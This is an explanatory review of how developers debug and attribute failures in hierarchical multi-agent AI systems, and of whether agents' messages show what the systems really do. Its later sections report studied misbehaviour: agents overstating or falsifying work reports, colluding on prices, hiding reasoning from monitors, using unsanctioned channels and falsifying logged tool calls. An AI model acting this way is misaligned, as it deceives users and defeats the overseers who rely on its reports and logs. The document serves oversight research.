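Anthropic's engineers could watch a live stream of events, but a bug in the control program, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in that stream. To find the cause, they had to open the container. Because it often held users' data, Anthropic says it essentially could not debug these failures.

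Anthropic then moved the log out of the container. The control program now adds each event to a stored session log, which it can extend but not rewrite. If the program crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

The session log is also separate from the model's context. On long runs, software has to cut or summarise the context without knowing which details later steps will need. In Anthropic's design, the originals stay in the log, and the agent can fetch any part of it, such as the few events before a particular action. If a summary in the margin case had dropped "in thousands", the agent could have looked it up in the log.

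A complete log of events does not show the exact input the model received at each step. Anthropic lets the control program transform events, for example by reorganising them, before passing them to the model. To find out why worker A wrote "4,200", a developer needs a log that includes the exact input to that call, or enough detail about the transformation to rebuild it.

### Studies of people debugging agents

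Researchers have tested several debugging tools on people, but the studies are small and mostly measure something short of a repair.

*InconLens* presents a tool for comparing repeated runs of one task. The tool proposes a list of milestones, such as "found the exchange rate", based on the orchestrator's messages. A developer corrects the list, and the tool then shows which runs reached each milestone, with links to the original logs. Five developers helped the researchers design the tool, and they asked for direct access to the logs as well as summaries.

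One of the five then used it on five runs in which Magentic-One had to rebalance an investment portfolio. All five failed, but at different stages. In some, the file agent could not find the right path. In others, the web agent kept searching the same sites until the sites required proof that it was human. No error message appeared, so the orchestrator let the searches continue. The runs that got further switched to a script that fetched the prices. Looking at only one run, the developer could easily have mistaken one of these problems for the whole explanation.

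Five other people with experience of agent systems tried the tool on the same case in sessions of about 70 minutes. They completed five tasks, such as finding where the runs diverged and checking a suspected cause in the logs. They rated the mental demand at 2.8 and their frustration at 2.2 on a seven-point scale, where lower is better. One said comparing logs by hand used to take hours. But nobody did the tasks with ordinary logs for comparison, and the instructions for each task specified which part of the tool to use. The study shows that participants found the tool manageable, but not how much faster or more accurate it made them.

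*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) lets developers pause a programming agent at chosen points, step through its run, and edit its prompts and tool calls along the way. In a study with twelve participants, average performance at interpreting a run rose only from 64% to 67% with the tool, a very small gain for a group that size. Participants also got better at finding bugs in the agent's own program, from a baseline of 17%. The low baseline suggests that people can follow what an agent did without being able to say what is wrong with its code.

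*DiLLS* tested layered summaries of multi-agent runs by asking participants to diagnose failures. Participants didn't have time to change the system and check whether their explanations were right. The study also had no agreed list of correct diagnoses, so it asked participants to point to evidence for each failure and explain how they would address it.

No published study appears to compare how quickly, or how often, people succeed in debugging a hierarchy and a single agent on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) says an orchestrator's sequential decisions are easier to follow than events passing between agents on a shared message channel. That is a judgement based on experience, and it compares two multi-agent designs, not a hierarchy with a single agent.

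A hierarchical system could be easier or harder to debug than a single agent. The orchestrator's messages give developers a short outline of the run, which is why *InconLens* takes its milestones from them. In the margin case, though, a milestone such as "revenue found" would hide the missing unit. Epperson and colleagues point out that developers debugging several agents must understand each one's behaviour, tools and memory, and whether the agents delegated and stopped appropriately. With a single agent, the developer has one history to read, but it may be very long if the task is long.

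## Can the agent and the step that caused a failure be found?

A complete trace shows what every agent did, but a developer still has to work out where the run went wrong. This task, called failure attribution, means identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Two tests of failure attribution, Who&When and TraceElephant, define responsibility differently and lead to different answers in the margin case.

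### Two rules for finding the culprit

Who&When comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, and let the later steps adjust. If the corrected run τ⁽ⁱ·ᵗ⁾ succeeds, the mistake was decisive:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ·ᵗ⁾) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

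A run can contain several decisive mistakes. The Who&When rule selects the earliest one, which is the pair (i, t) with the smallest *t* among those where Δ(i, t) = 1.

TraceElephant, the test that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced in April 2026, defines the failure step as the earliest point at which failure is inevitable:

t\* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation of the run after step t fails

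The agent that acted at t\* is responsible. If a later agent's job is to catch a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it.

| | Who&When rule | TraceElephant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | The point where an agent misses the last expected chance of recovery |
| Culprit in the margin case | Worker A, step 4 | The verifier, step 7 |
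| Repair this suggests | Require a unit in every report | Make the verifier open the filing |

If worker A had reported "$4.2 million" at step 4, the analyst would have calculated 15% and the user would have got the right answer. The run would also have succeeded if the analyst had asked for the unit at step 6, or if the verifier had opened the filing at step 7. All three mistakes are decisive, and worker A's came first. Under the TraceElephant rule, however, worker A's mistake did not make failure inevitable, because the verifier could still have caught it.

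Both rules require more judgement than their formulas show. For Who&When, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. If the orchestrator made a mistake at step 3 by not asking for a unit in its assignment, then the orchestrator is responsible for the failure. TraceElephant's formula, taken literally, doesn't identify the verifier as responsible; the verifier is responsible only because checking was its job. After step 7 the orchestrator could still have rejected a margin of 0.015%, so failure was not yet inevitable.

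A change that would have saved the run doesn't always identify the agent at fault, either. Suppose worker B had copied its figure in thousands, as worker A did, and reported "630". The analyst would have divided 630 by 4,200 and got exactly 15%, even though neither report would have had a unit.

Which agent is at fault in the margin case therefore depends on the rule. A sensible developer would make both repairs, since requiring a unit prevents this error and a better check would catch others too. But a program that identified worker A as the cause would get full marks for this run on one test and none on the other, so scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

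*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that several pairs of agent and step may pass the correction test. Some researchers no longer look for a single answer. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one example, these are steps 4, 7 and 14. *ASCon* (2026) looks for a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) excludes some failed runs from its analysis of first mistakes because they contain no single decisive mistake.

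### The starting point: Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for individual questions, and 58 come from Magentic-One. The questions are from GAIA and AssistantBench, another set of realistic research tasks. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

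Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the culprit in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages their results over the two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
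|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The study's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. The best method for finding the step was less than three percentage points better than guessing. On Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

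Approximate answers were more useful. The method that read the whole log placed 43% of Magentic-One's errors within five steps of the labeled step. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if the methods were wrong about many individual failures.

Part of the difficulty came from the prompts and the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' guidelines. They also reviewed the labels of 29 runs on GAIA questions and found 14 of them uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped:

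- In nine runs, the system had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive mistake.
- In five, the blame was hard to divide between agents. In one attempt, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

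GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o's gap was smaller, at 44% and 24%. Any system that replans, as Magentic-One does in its outer loop, is likely to produce the first kind of uncertainty.

### What full traces add

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full input to each model call. TraceElephant adds those inputs, along with the tool results, each agent's configuration and the system's code. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Three annotators first labelled runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

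With GPT-4o, the best method that only reads the trace is an agent that looks up individual steps as it needs them. Knowing the correct answer or the test results for the original task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without that information, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%. The researchers also removed parts of the trace:

| What the attributing agent could read | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
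|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata about the agents and system | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54 | 17 |

Because the runs and labels stayed the same, this is good evidence that the missing information caused the drop.

Re-running part of the failed run helped a little more. An agent first proposes up to three possible mistakes. For each one, software replays the run to that step, adds guidance to avoid the mistake, and lets the system continue for three steps. The agent then checks whether the expected improvement appeared. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Because the system continues for only three steps, this check can show that its behaviour improved but not that the task would have succeeded.

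### Is the culprit easier to find in a hierarchy?

If separate roles make faults easier to trace, attribution should work better on Captain-Agent and Magentic-One than on SWE-Agent. TraceElephant's scores show little difference:

| System | Agent or component, trace only (%) | Step, trace only (%) | Step, with re-running (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | 67.1 | 30.6 | 32.9 |
| Magentic-One | 67.0 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
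| SWE-Agent | 63.6 | 29.6 | 34.1 |

These figures don't support a claim that hierarchies have a large advantage, but they can't rule one out. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One answered research questions, while SWE-Agent changed code in existing software projects. The attributing model also received different evidence, with the correct answer provided for the research questions and the results of automated tests for the software tasks.

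The "agent" scores also measure different things. SWE-Agent has only one agent, so the annotators assigned blame to its components for planning, orchestration and tool use. Naming one of those components is a different task from choosing between a web agent and a file agent. With only 44 SWE-Agent runs, a single run also changes the score by more than two points. For a clean comparison, researchers would have to give a hierarchy and a single agent the same tasks and model, and label both sets of runs by the same rule.

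Magentic-One's results suggest that early mistakes are harder to trace in a system with an orchestrator. Attribution found the decisive step only 8% of the time when it was in the first third of a run, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that a bad plan or assignment often leaves no visible sign until later work fails. By then, the log may contain many steps by workers that did what the orchestrator asked.

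### How the newer methods work

Labelled failures are scarce because labelling them by hand is slow. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 automatically. For a failed run, a model that knew the correct answer proposed a correction to the first step, and software replayed the rest. If the run still failed, the model moved on to the next step, until one correction led to success. This applies the Who&When rule directly. For successful runs, the researchers corrupted one step and kept the run if it then failed, so they knew which step was at fault.

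They used these runs to train a small model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for naming the right agent and giving partial credit for naming a nearby step. On Who&When's Magentic-One runs, with the correct answers available, it found the decisive step 20.7% of the time (12 runs), compared with 17.2% (10 runs) for Claude Sonnet 4. On the CaptainAgent runs, without the correct answers, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, at 38.8% against 37.3%.

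*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) follows information through a run instead of reading the steps in order. It builds a graph that links each piece of information to the later pieces that depend on it, then works backwards from the wrong answer. In the margin case, the graph would connect the analyst's "4,200" to the filing, a link that an ordinary trace lacks. GraphTracer scored 28.6% on the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% on the others, again with the correct answers available.

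*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also describes ECHO and FAMAS, two methods from 2025. ECHO presents a run at several levels of detail to a panel of model-based analysts, which vote on the cause of the failure. FAMAS repeats the failed task many times and compares the resulting runs statistically. If worker A's report lacked a unit in most failed runs and had one in most successful runs, FAMAS would treat worker A as the most likely cause. The method needs many extra runs and a failure that doesn't happen every time.

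TraceElephant found no runnable code for AgenTracer, GraphTracer, ECHO or FAMAS, and its attempts to reproduce them did not match any of the published scores. Comparisons are therefore more informative when one team runs every method under the same conditions.

Luo, Ling and Fang made such a comparison in *CoLFA* (November 2026). Their own method starts with the agent that gave the final answer and looks for assignments, mentions of other agents, and distinctive numbers or phrases that also appear in earlier steps. It then gives a model detailed records of the linked steps and a short outline of the rest, and the model identifies the source of the failure in a single call. In the margin case, "4,200" would link the analyst's calculation to worker A's report. If the agents had passed on the figure in different words, the link might be harder to find.

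Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, pay particular attention to handoffs. Their method, RCTA, uses summaries to select suspicious steps, retrieves the original text, and compares each step with the instruction the agent had received. If the mistake was already in the instruction, the sender is to blame, not the worker that followed it. This distinction is useful for a hierarchy, but it depends on a log that includes the instructions.

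The computation needed to find failures has become a concern as runs get longer. In Luo and colleagues' tests, *DCFA* (2026), which analyses chains of dependent steps, used between 107,000 and 141,000 tokens per Who&When run, while CoLFA used about 7,000. Zhu (2026) reports that *StepFinder*, which gives each step an error score instead of generating text, takes 79% less time to run than the fastest LLM-based method.

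A more unusual approach is to look for the failure in a model's internal activity. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of small open models as they processed failed runs. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier found the decisive step in 48% of the CaptainAgent runs, while the model's own answers were correct at most 14% of the time. The researchers conclude that such models contain relevant information that is missing from their answers. The classifiers were trained on labelled runs, so the method still depends on human judgements.

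### The best results in late 2026

These are the highest scores for finding the exact step among the studies discussed here that tested a method on every run in the set. Each is shown with the same method's score for finding the agent. Luo and colleagues included RAFFLES in their comparison, an earlier method that examines possible causes of a failure in several rounds.

| Test | Failed runs | Method and model | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
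|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 46.7 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One only | 58 | RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.1 | 36.2 |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Re-running, GPT-4o | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1 | 24.1 |

The step score on Who&When has roughly tripled since 2025, but better models account for much of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues got 52% on the CaptainAgent runs and 36% on the Magentic-One runs just by prompting GPT-5.6 Terra. These percentages fit tests on 63 and 28 runs, which would make the overall score 47%, about the same as CoLFA's. Claude Opus 4.8 found the failure step in 39% of the Magentic-One runs, one run more than GPT-5.6 Terra.

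CoLFA's lead over rival methods is also modest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it found about four more steps than the next best method on all of Who&When. Its larger advantage is that it used a third as many tokens. TraceElephant's figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models would probably do better on that test too.

LongRCA is harder. Its runs average 156 steps, and half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive step. In one example, which closely resembles the margin case, a travel-planning agent treated a price per night as the total for two nights. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a mistake about food and activities, but didn't correct the lodging price.

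People also find these runs hard to judge. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they named the same role 66% of the time and the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs of labels, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements and removed cases they couldn't resolve. RCTA's 24% for the step looks less poor when compared with the annotators' 40% agreement than with a perfect score. Its 51% for the agent is less impressive than it seems, because always naming the most commonly responsible role in each group of tasks would score 40%.

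### Does attribution lead to repairs?

Researchers have used attribution to help repair some failed runs, but they have not shown that more accurate attribution leads to more repairs. Luo and colleagues say this still needs testing for CoLFA.

In the AgenTracer study, the trained model analysed each failed run and passed its reasoning to the system for another attempt. Over three rounds, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%, depending on the system and the task. Two older feedback methods, both using GPT-4.1, helped less and sometimes lowered performance. Because AgenTracer's feedback was a full explanation, not just the name of an agent and a step, the gain might have come from general advice that would have helped even if the model had identified the wrong agent or step. GraphTracer's abstract gives the same range of improvement, but the experiments described in the paper measure only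 attribution.

DoVer, a method from Ma and colleagues, tests suspected causes more directly. It divides a failed run into attempts, one for each plan, and proposes a cause of failure for each attempt. It then edits the plan or the orchestrator's instruction at the suspected point and reruns the system from there, three times per edit. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on Who&When's questions for Magentic-One, 27.5% on easier GAIA questions and, with another system, 49.0% on school mathematics problems.

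Some of these runs would have succeeded without any edit, because a second attempt may go differently. The comparison methods don't show how many, because neither repeated the run from the suspected step without an edit. One revised the final answer after the run, and the other added criticism at the end and let the agents continue for one more round. Neither method made any of 26 failed GAIA runs succeed.

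On the harder questions, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because a worker could not carry out the new instruction. From these tests, the developers learned that the web agent had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and could not process PDFs properly. After they fixed both problems, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. In those cases, a person had to change a worker's tools to make a lasting repair.

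Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured causes without relying on anyone's opinion of the log. They studied a single programming agent and restarted it many times from different points in each failed run. The share of restarts that succeeded gives V(hₜ), the agent's chance of success after step *t*. The loss at a step is then:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

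In a failed run, these losses add up to the original chance of success, so several steps can share responsibility. Suppose worker A leaves out the unit in 20% of runs, the verifier catches half of these omissions, and nothing else goes wrong. The system starts with a 90% chance of success. That chance falls to 50% when worker A omits the unit and to zero when the verifier approves the result. Worker A accounts for 40 of the 90 percentage points lost, or 44%, and the verifier for 50, or 56%. On this measure, Who&When and TraceElephant each identify one part of the loss.

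Shen and colleagues measured 47 failed runs in this way, using an average of 331 restarts for each. In 30 of them, the agent's chance of success declined gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 labelled steps they tested, the chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because simulated repeats of the measurement identified the same step only 28% of the time.

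GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of these mistakes may have been real but harmless, since *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) finds errors in 36.9% of successful research runs.

Shen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the agent abandoned a failing run and started again with its remaining budget. Restarting at the point chosen from their measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

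Restarting the task can miss a step that is worth repairing, however. If worker A left out the unit in every run, the chance of success would be equally low before and after step 4, so the measurement would show no loss there, even though adding the unit at that step would fix the answer. To find out whether a suspected step is worth repairing, a developer has to correct it and run the rest of the task, preferably several times.

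## Do readable messages show what the system is actually doing?

The best argument that a hierarchy is transparent starts from how little each worker knows:

1. Workers don't share a context, so anything one agent needs from another has to pass through a message.
2. The messages are in human language.
3. The software logs every channel the agents use.
4. An observer who reads the log can therefore follow the flow of information through the system.

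A single agent can combine facts inside the model's computation without writing anything down. In the margin case, worker A's figure can't reach the analyst unless some agent writes it in a message, which the observer can read.

The argument also relies on the unstated premises that the messages are true and that someone reads them. If the messages are false, the observer learns only what the agents told each other.

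### Facts that never enter a message

Under the first premise, information can pass only through messages, but that doesn't guarantee that it will. Worker A, for example, read the words "in thousands" and left them out.

Groups of agents can often choose wrongly when facts held by one agent don't reach the others. Anthropic tested groups of four agents, each with facts that the others lacked, over 400 episodes per model. The groups did worse than a coin toss with every model except Mythos 5, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

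Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus forms. A fact that one agent mentions and the others ignore is still in the transcript. But if the agent never mentions it, someone reading the messages sees four agents agreeing for sensible reasons, and would find the missing fact only by checking the agents' inputs.

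These groups had no orchestrator to ask each agent for its facts. Even with an orchestrator, a worker with a narrow assignment may not realise that a fact matters, and the orchestrator can't ask about a heading it has never seen.

### Coordination without messages

Agents can also coordinate when no message passes between them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, played a pricing game in which sellers with identical costs compete for customers. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A log of that channel would have revealed the collusion, since one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

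Anthropic then removed all direct channels between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition can also end up at the same price, close to cost. An observer would have to compare the prices with the costs, since there were no messages to search for an agreement.

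Unlike these rival agents, workers in a hierarchy serve one orchestrator, but they often share files, a code repository or a task list, and can respond to each other's changes there. They also often share a model, which can make them act alike without any contact. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several agents across several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". To detect coordination through a shared workspace, an observer needs a record of what each agent read and changed there, as well as the messages.

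### Do workers' reports match their work?

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong or unsupported. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and programming agents. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

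Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, for example, added code to create missing database tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, so a log of its edits would have seemed to confirm the report. The user found the problem by restarting the server.

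*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether delegation makes reports more accurate. The researchers first gave twelve models up to five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

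In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file untouched. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't report the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file.

Smyth and colleagues then had six of the models repeat the tasks, once told to use workers and once told not to, for 1,200 runs in total. With workers, the agents touched every file in more runs, although the increase was not significant for GPT-5.6 Terra. Among the runs that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models.

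That rise doesn't mean that delegation produced more misleading reports overall, because delegation also left fewer runs incomplete. The gaps in those that remained may have been harder to notice. But 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews with delegation, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap, so the results give little reason to expect an orchestrator to find and disclose gaps in its workers' coverage.

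The main measure combines what the orchestrator and its workers read, so it doesn't show which of them first misstated the coverage. Smyth and colleagues do quote documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on workers' claims to users without verifying them. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

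Even accurate reports leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. The agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its tool calls, and a model that read only this message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. This isn't a fault in itself, since any summary has to leave things out.

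Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. This is more worrying than the first result for an observer who relies on plans and reports. In the margin case, a verifier that skipped its planned check might still report doing it, so the plan and the report would agree. The study compared the records using only six broad types of action, so its measure can't show whether any particular report was false.

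Agents can misreport how they usually behave, so their answers need checking. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they respond to their own mistakes, and in 96% of the answers the models said they explicitly admit them. In actual tasks, they did so 23% of the time.

An orchestrator can sometimes detect a false report by comparing it with others. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. Mythos 5 made about 85% of its decisions correctly even when that rate was higher, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The agent could catch the lying scout only because the scouts' reports overlapped. In the margin system, only worker A reports revenue, so the orchestrator has no other report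 to check that figure against.

### Does the written reasoning fill the gaps?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If worker A wrote "the table is in thousands, but I was asked only for the figure", an observer would know why the unit was missing.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this text to be useful in monitoring:

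- The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read the text.
- The text matches the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour described in it.
- The text helps the monitor do better than it would with the agent's actions alone.

Developers report that some of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary text and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most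 powerful models, and Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remains legible.

A model may also do more of its reasoning without words. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's internal design repeats computations in a way that leaves some reasoning steps unwritten. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and that no leading model is confirmed to use an architecture that reasons in internal states instead of text.

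This trend would give hierarchies an advantage. If worker A reasoned silently, it would still have to put its result in a message, whereas a single agent could go from the filing to the wrong margin without writing down either figure. But a worker's report might be the only readable text from a long subtask, and the worker may leave things out of it.

### Systems that replace messages with internal states

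The second premise, that messages are in human language, fails completely in some experimental systems. They use the KV cache, which normally just saves a model from reprocessing text and holds numbers for each token at each of the model's layers. In LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents pass on the cache itself:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions.
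2. Instead of choosing a word, it takes *h*, the list of numbers from its last layer, and feeds it back in as the next input. A fixed matrix first converts it into the form the model expects: *e* = *hW*ₐ. The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps.
3. Software copies the agent's cache from every layer and places it in front of the next agent's own cache.
4. Only the last agent writes text.

The cache covers both what the first agent read and what it computed. With this kind of handoff, the analyst in the margin case would have received information about the whole filing, including "in thousands", which might have prevented the error.

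Zou and colleagues tested a hierarchical version in which specialists in mathematics, science and code passed their work to a summariser. On average, it ran 4.3 times as fast as the same system with text messages and produced 84% fewer tokens. They also report an average accuracy gain of 4.6% over the text version. But its average lead is less than one percentage point across the 24 comparisons they list for the Qwen models, so its main advantages are speed and lower token use.

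LatentMAS needs agents whose models have the same internal structure. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to convert one model's cache for use by a different model. This was about 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text messages and raised accuracy by roughly 3% to 5%. In one test with two very small models, passing the cache took 445 milliseconds, while exchanging text took 1,596, mostly because the sender had to write an 80-token message. Newer systems try to send less, such as the one in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which transmits the cache from a single layer.

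When agents pass caches instead of text, an observer can't read the handoff, because even if software saved every cache, a person would see only numbers. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the cache an agent should have received with one from a different question, and found in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that even the researchers who build these systems can misjudge what the caches convey.

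When the receiver needed facts that only the sender had seen, the correct cache carried them. With that cache, the Qwen3-8B receiver answered every question correctly, compared with about 24% when the cache came from a sender that had seen irrelevant facts. But on several standard tests that the receiver could attempt alone, a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as the right one. On medical exam questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while swapping it for the wrong one lowered accuracy by only 0.4, so almost all of the benefit came from having some well-formed cache, whatever question it was about. If the agents had exchanged text, anyone reading it could have seen that a message was about the wrong question.

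Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context. The next agent receives only the cache, so the text is only for the observer. They checked these text answers on 100 school mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong.

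This shows that the text helps predict failures, but not that it reflects what the cache conveyed. The same model produced the text and the cache from the same context, so it might get a hard problem wrong in both for unrelated reasons. One of the researchers' examples also shows how hard the text can be to interpret. The system had to price a doll that cost as much as three action figures, but it added the cost of a toy car. Zou and colleagues trace the error to the third agent, the refiner, although the doll's price already depended on the car in the second agent's debug text.

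Tampering would also be hard to detect. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for checking whether a cache has changed on its way between agents. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes combining internal states with text as a way to keep more control than a purely internal exchange allows.

The experiments by Zou, Fu, Cheng and their colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Systems such as Claude Code pass written reports between agents, so in practice the second premise still largely holds.

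### Could joint training make messages harder to read?

Agents' text messages might also become less readable if developers train the agents to work together. Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that hand-written roles would give way to models trained to start and coordinate other agents as needed. It expects such systems to be more flexible than ones in which a prompt specifies how many workers to use.

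Training of this kind would probably reward the team for its result. If long messages added delay or expense, agents would have an incentive to shorten them, and a sender and receiver trained together could adapt to each other's shorthand. "4.2k ok" might come to mean "revenue is 4,200, in thousands, and I compared it with the filing". An observer might read this as $4,200, even though the analyst would interpret it correctly.

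The evidence for this risk comes from the reasoning of single models. Davies and Bearman list compression and drift away from ordinary language among the known threats to readable reasoning. They also warn that penalising certain content in a model's reasoning can teach it to hide that content without changing its behaviour. Similar pressures could affect messages between agents, though messages that also go to users or to other companies' agents have to remain understandable. Developers could test for the problem by checking whether people can answer questions about a run from its messages, both before and after joint training.

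### Channels outside the log

The third premise, that the software logs every channel, depends on developers knowing what the channels are. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A diagram of which agents may message each other would not have included that board.

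Logging every tool call gives better protection than logging only the official messages, because an agent generally needs a tool to reach anything outside its context. The investigators had such records and could trace most of the communication back to the agents that wrote it. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that about 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, in small-scale tests. Auditors therefore need to know whether agents can interfere with the software that writes the log.

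### Who reads the logs?

Three METR investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Suppose each transcript were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

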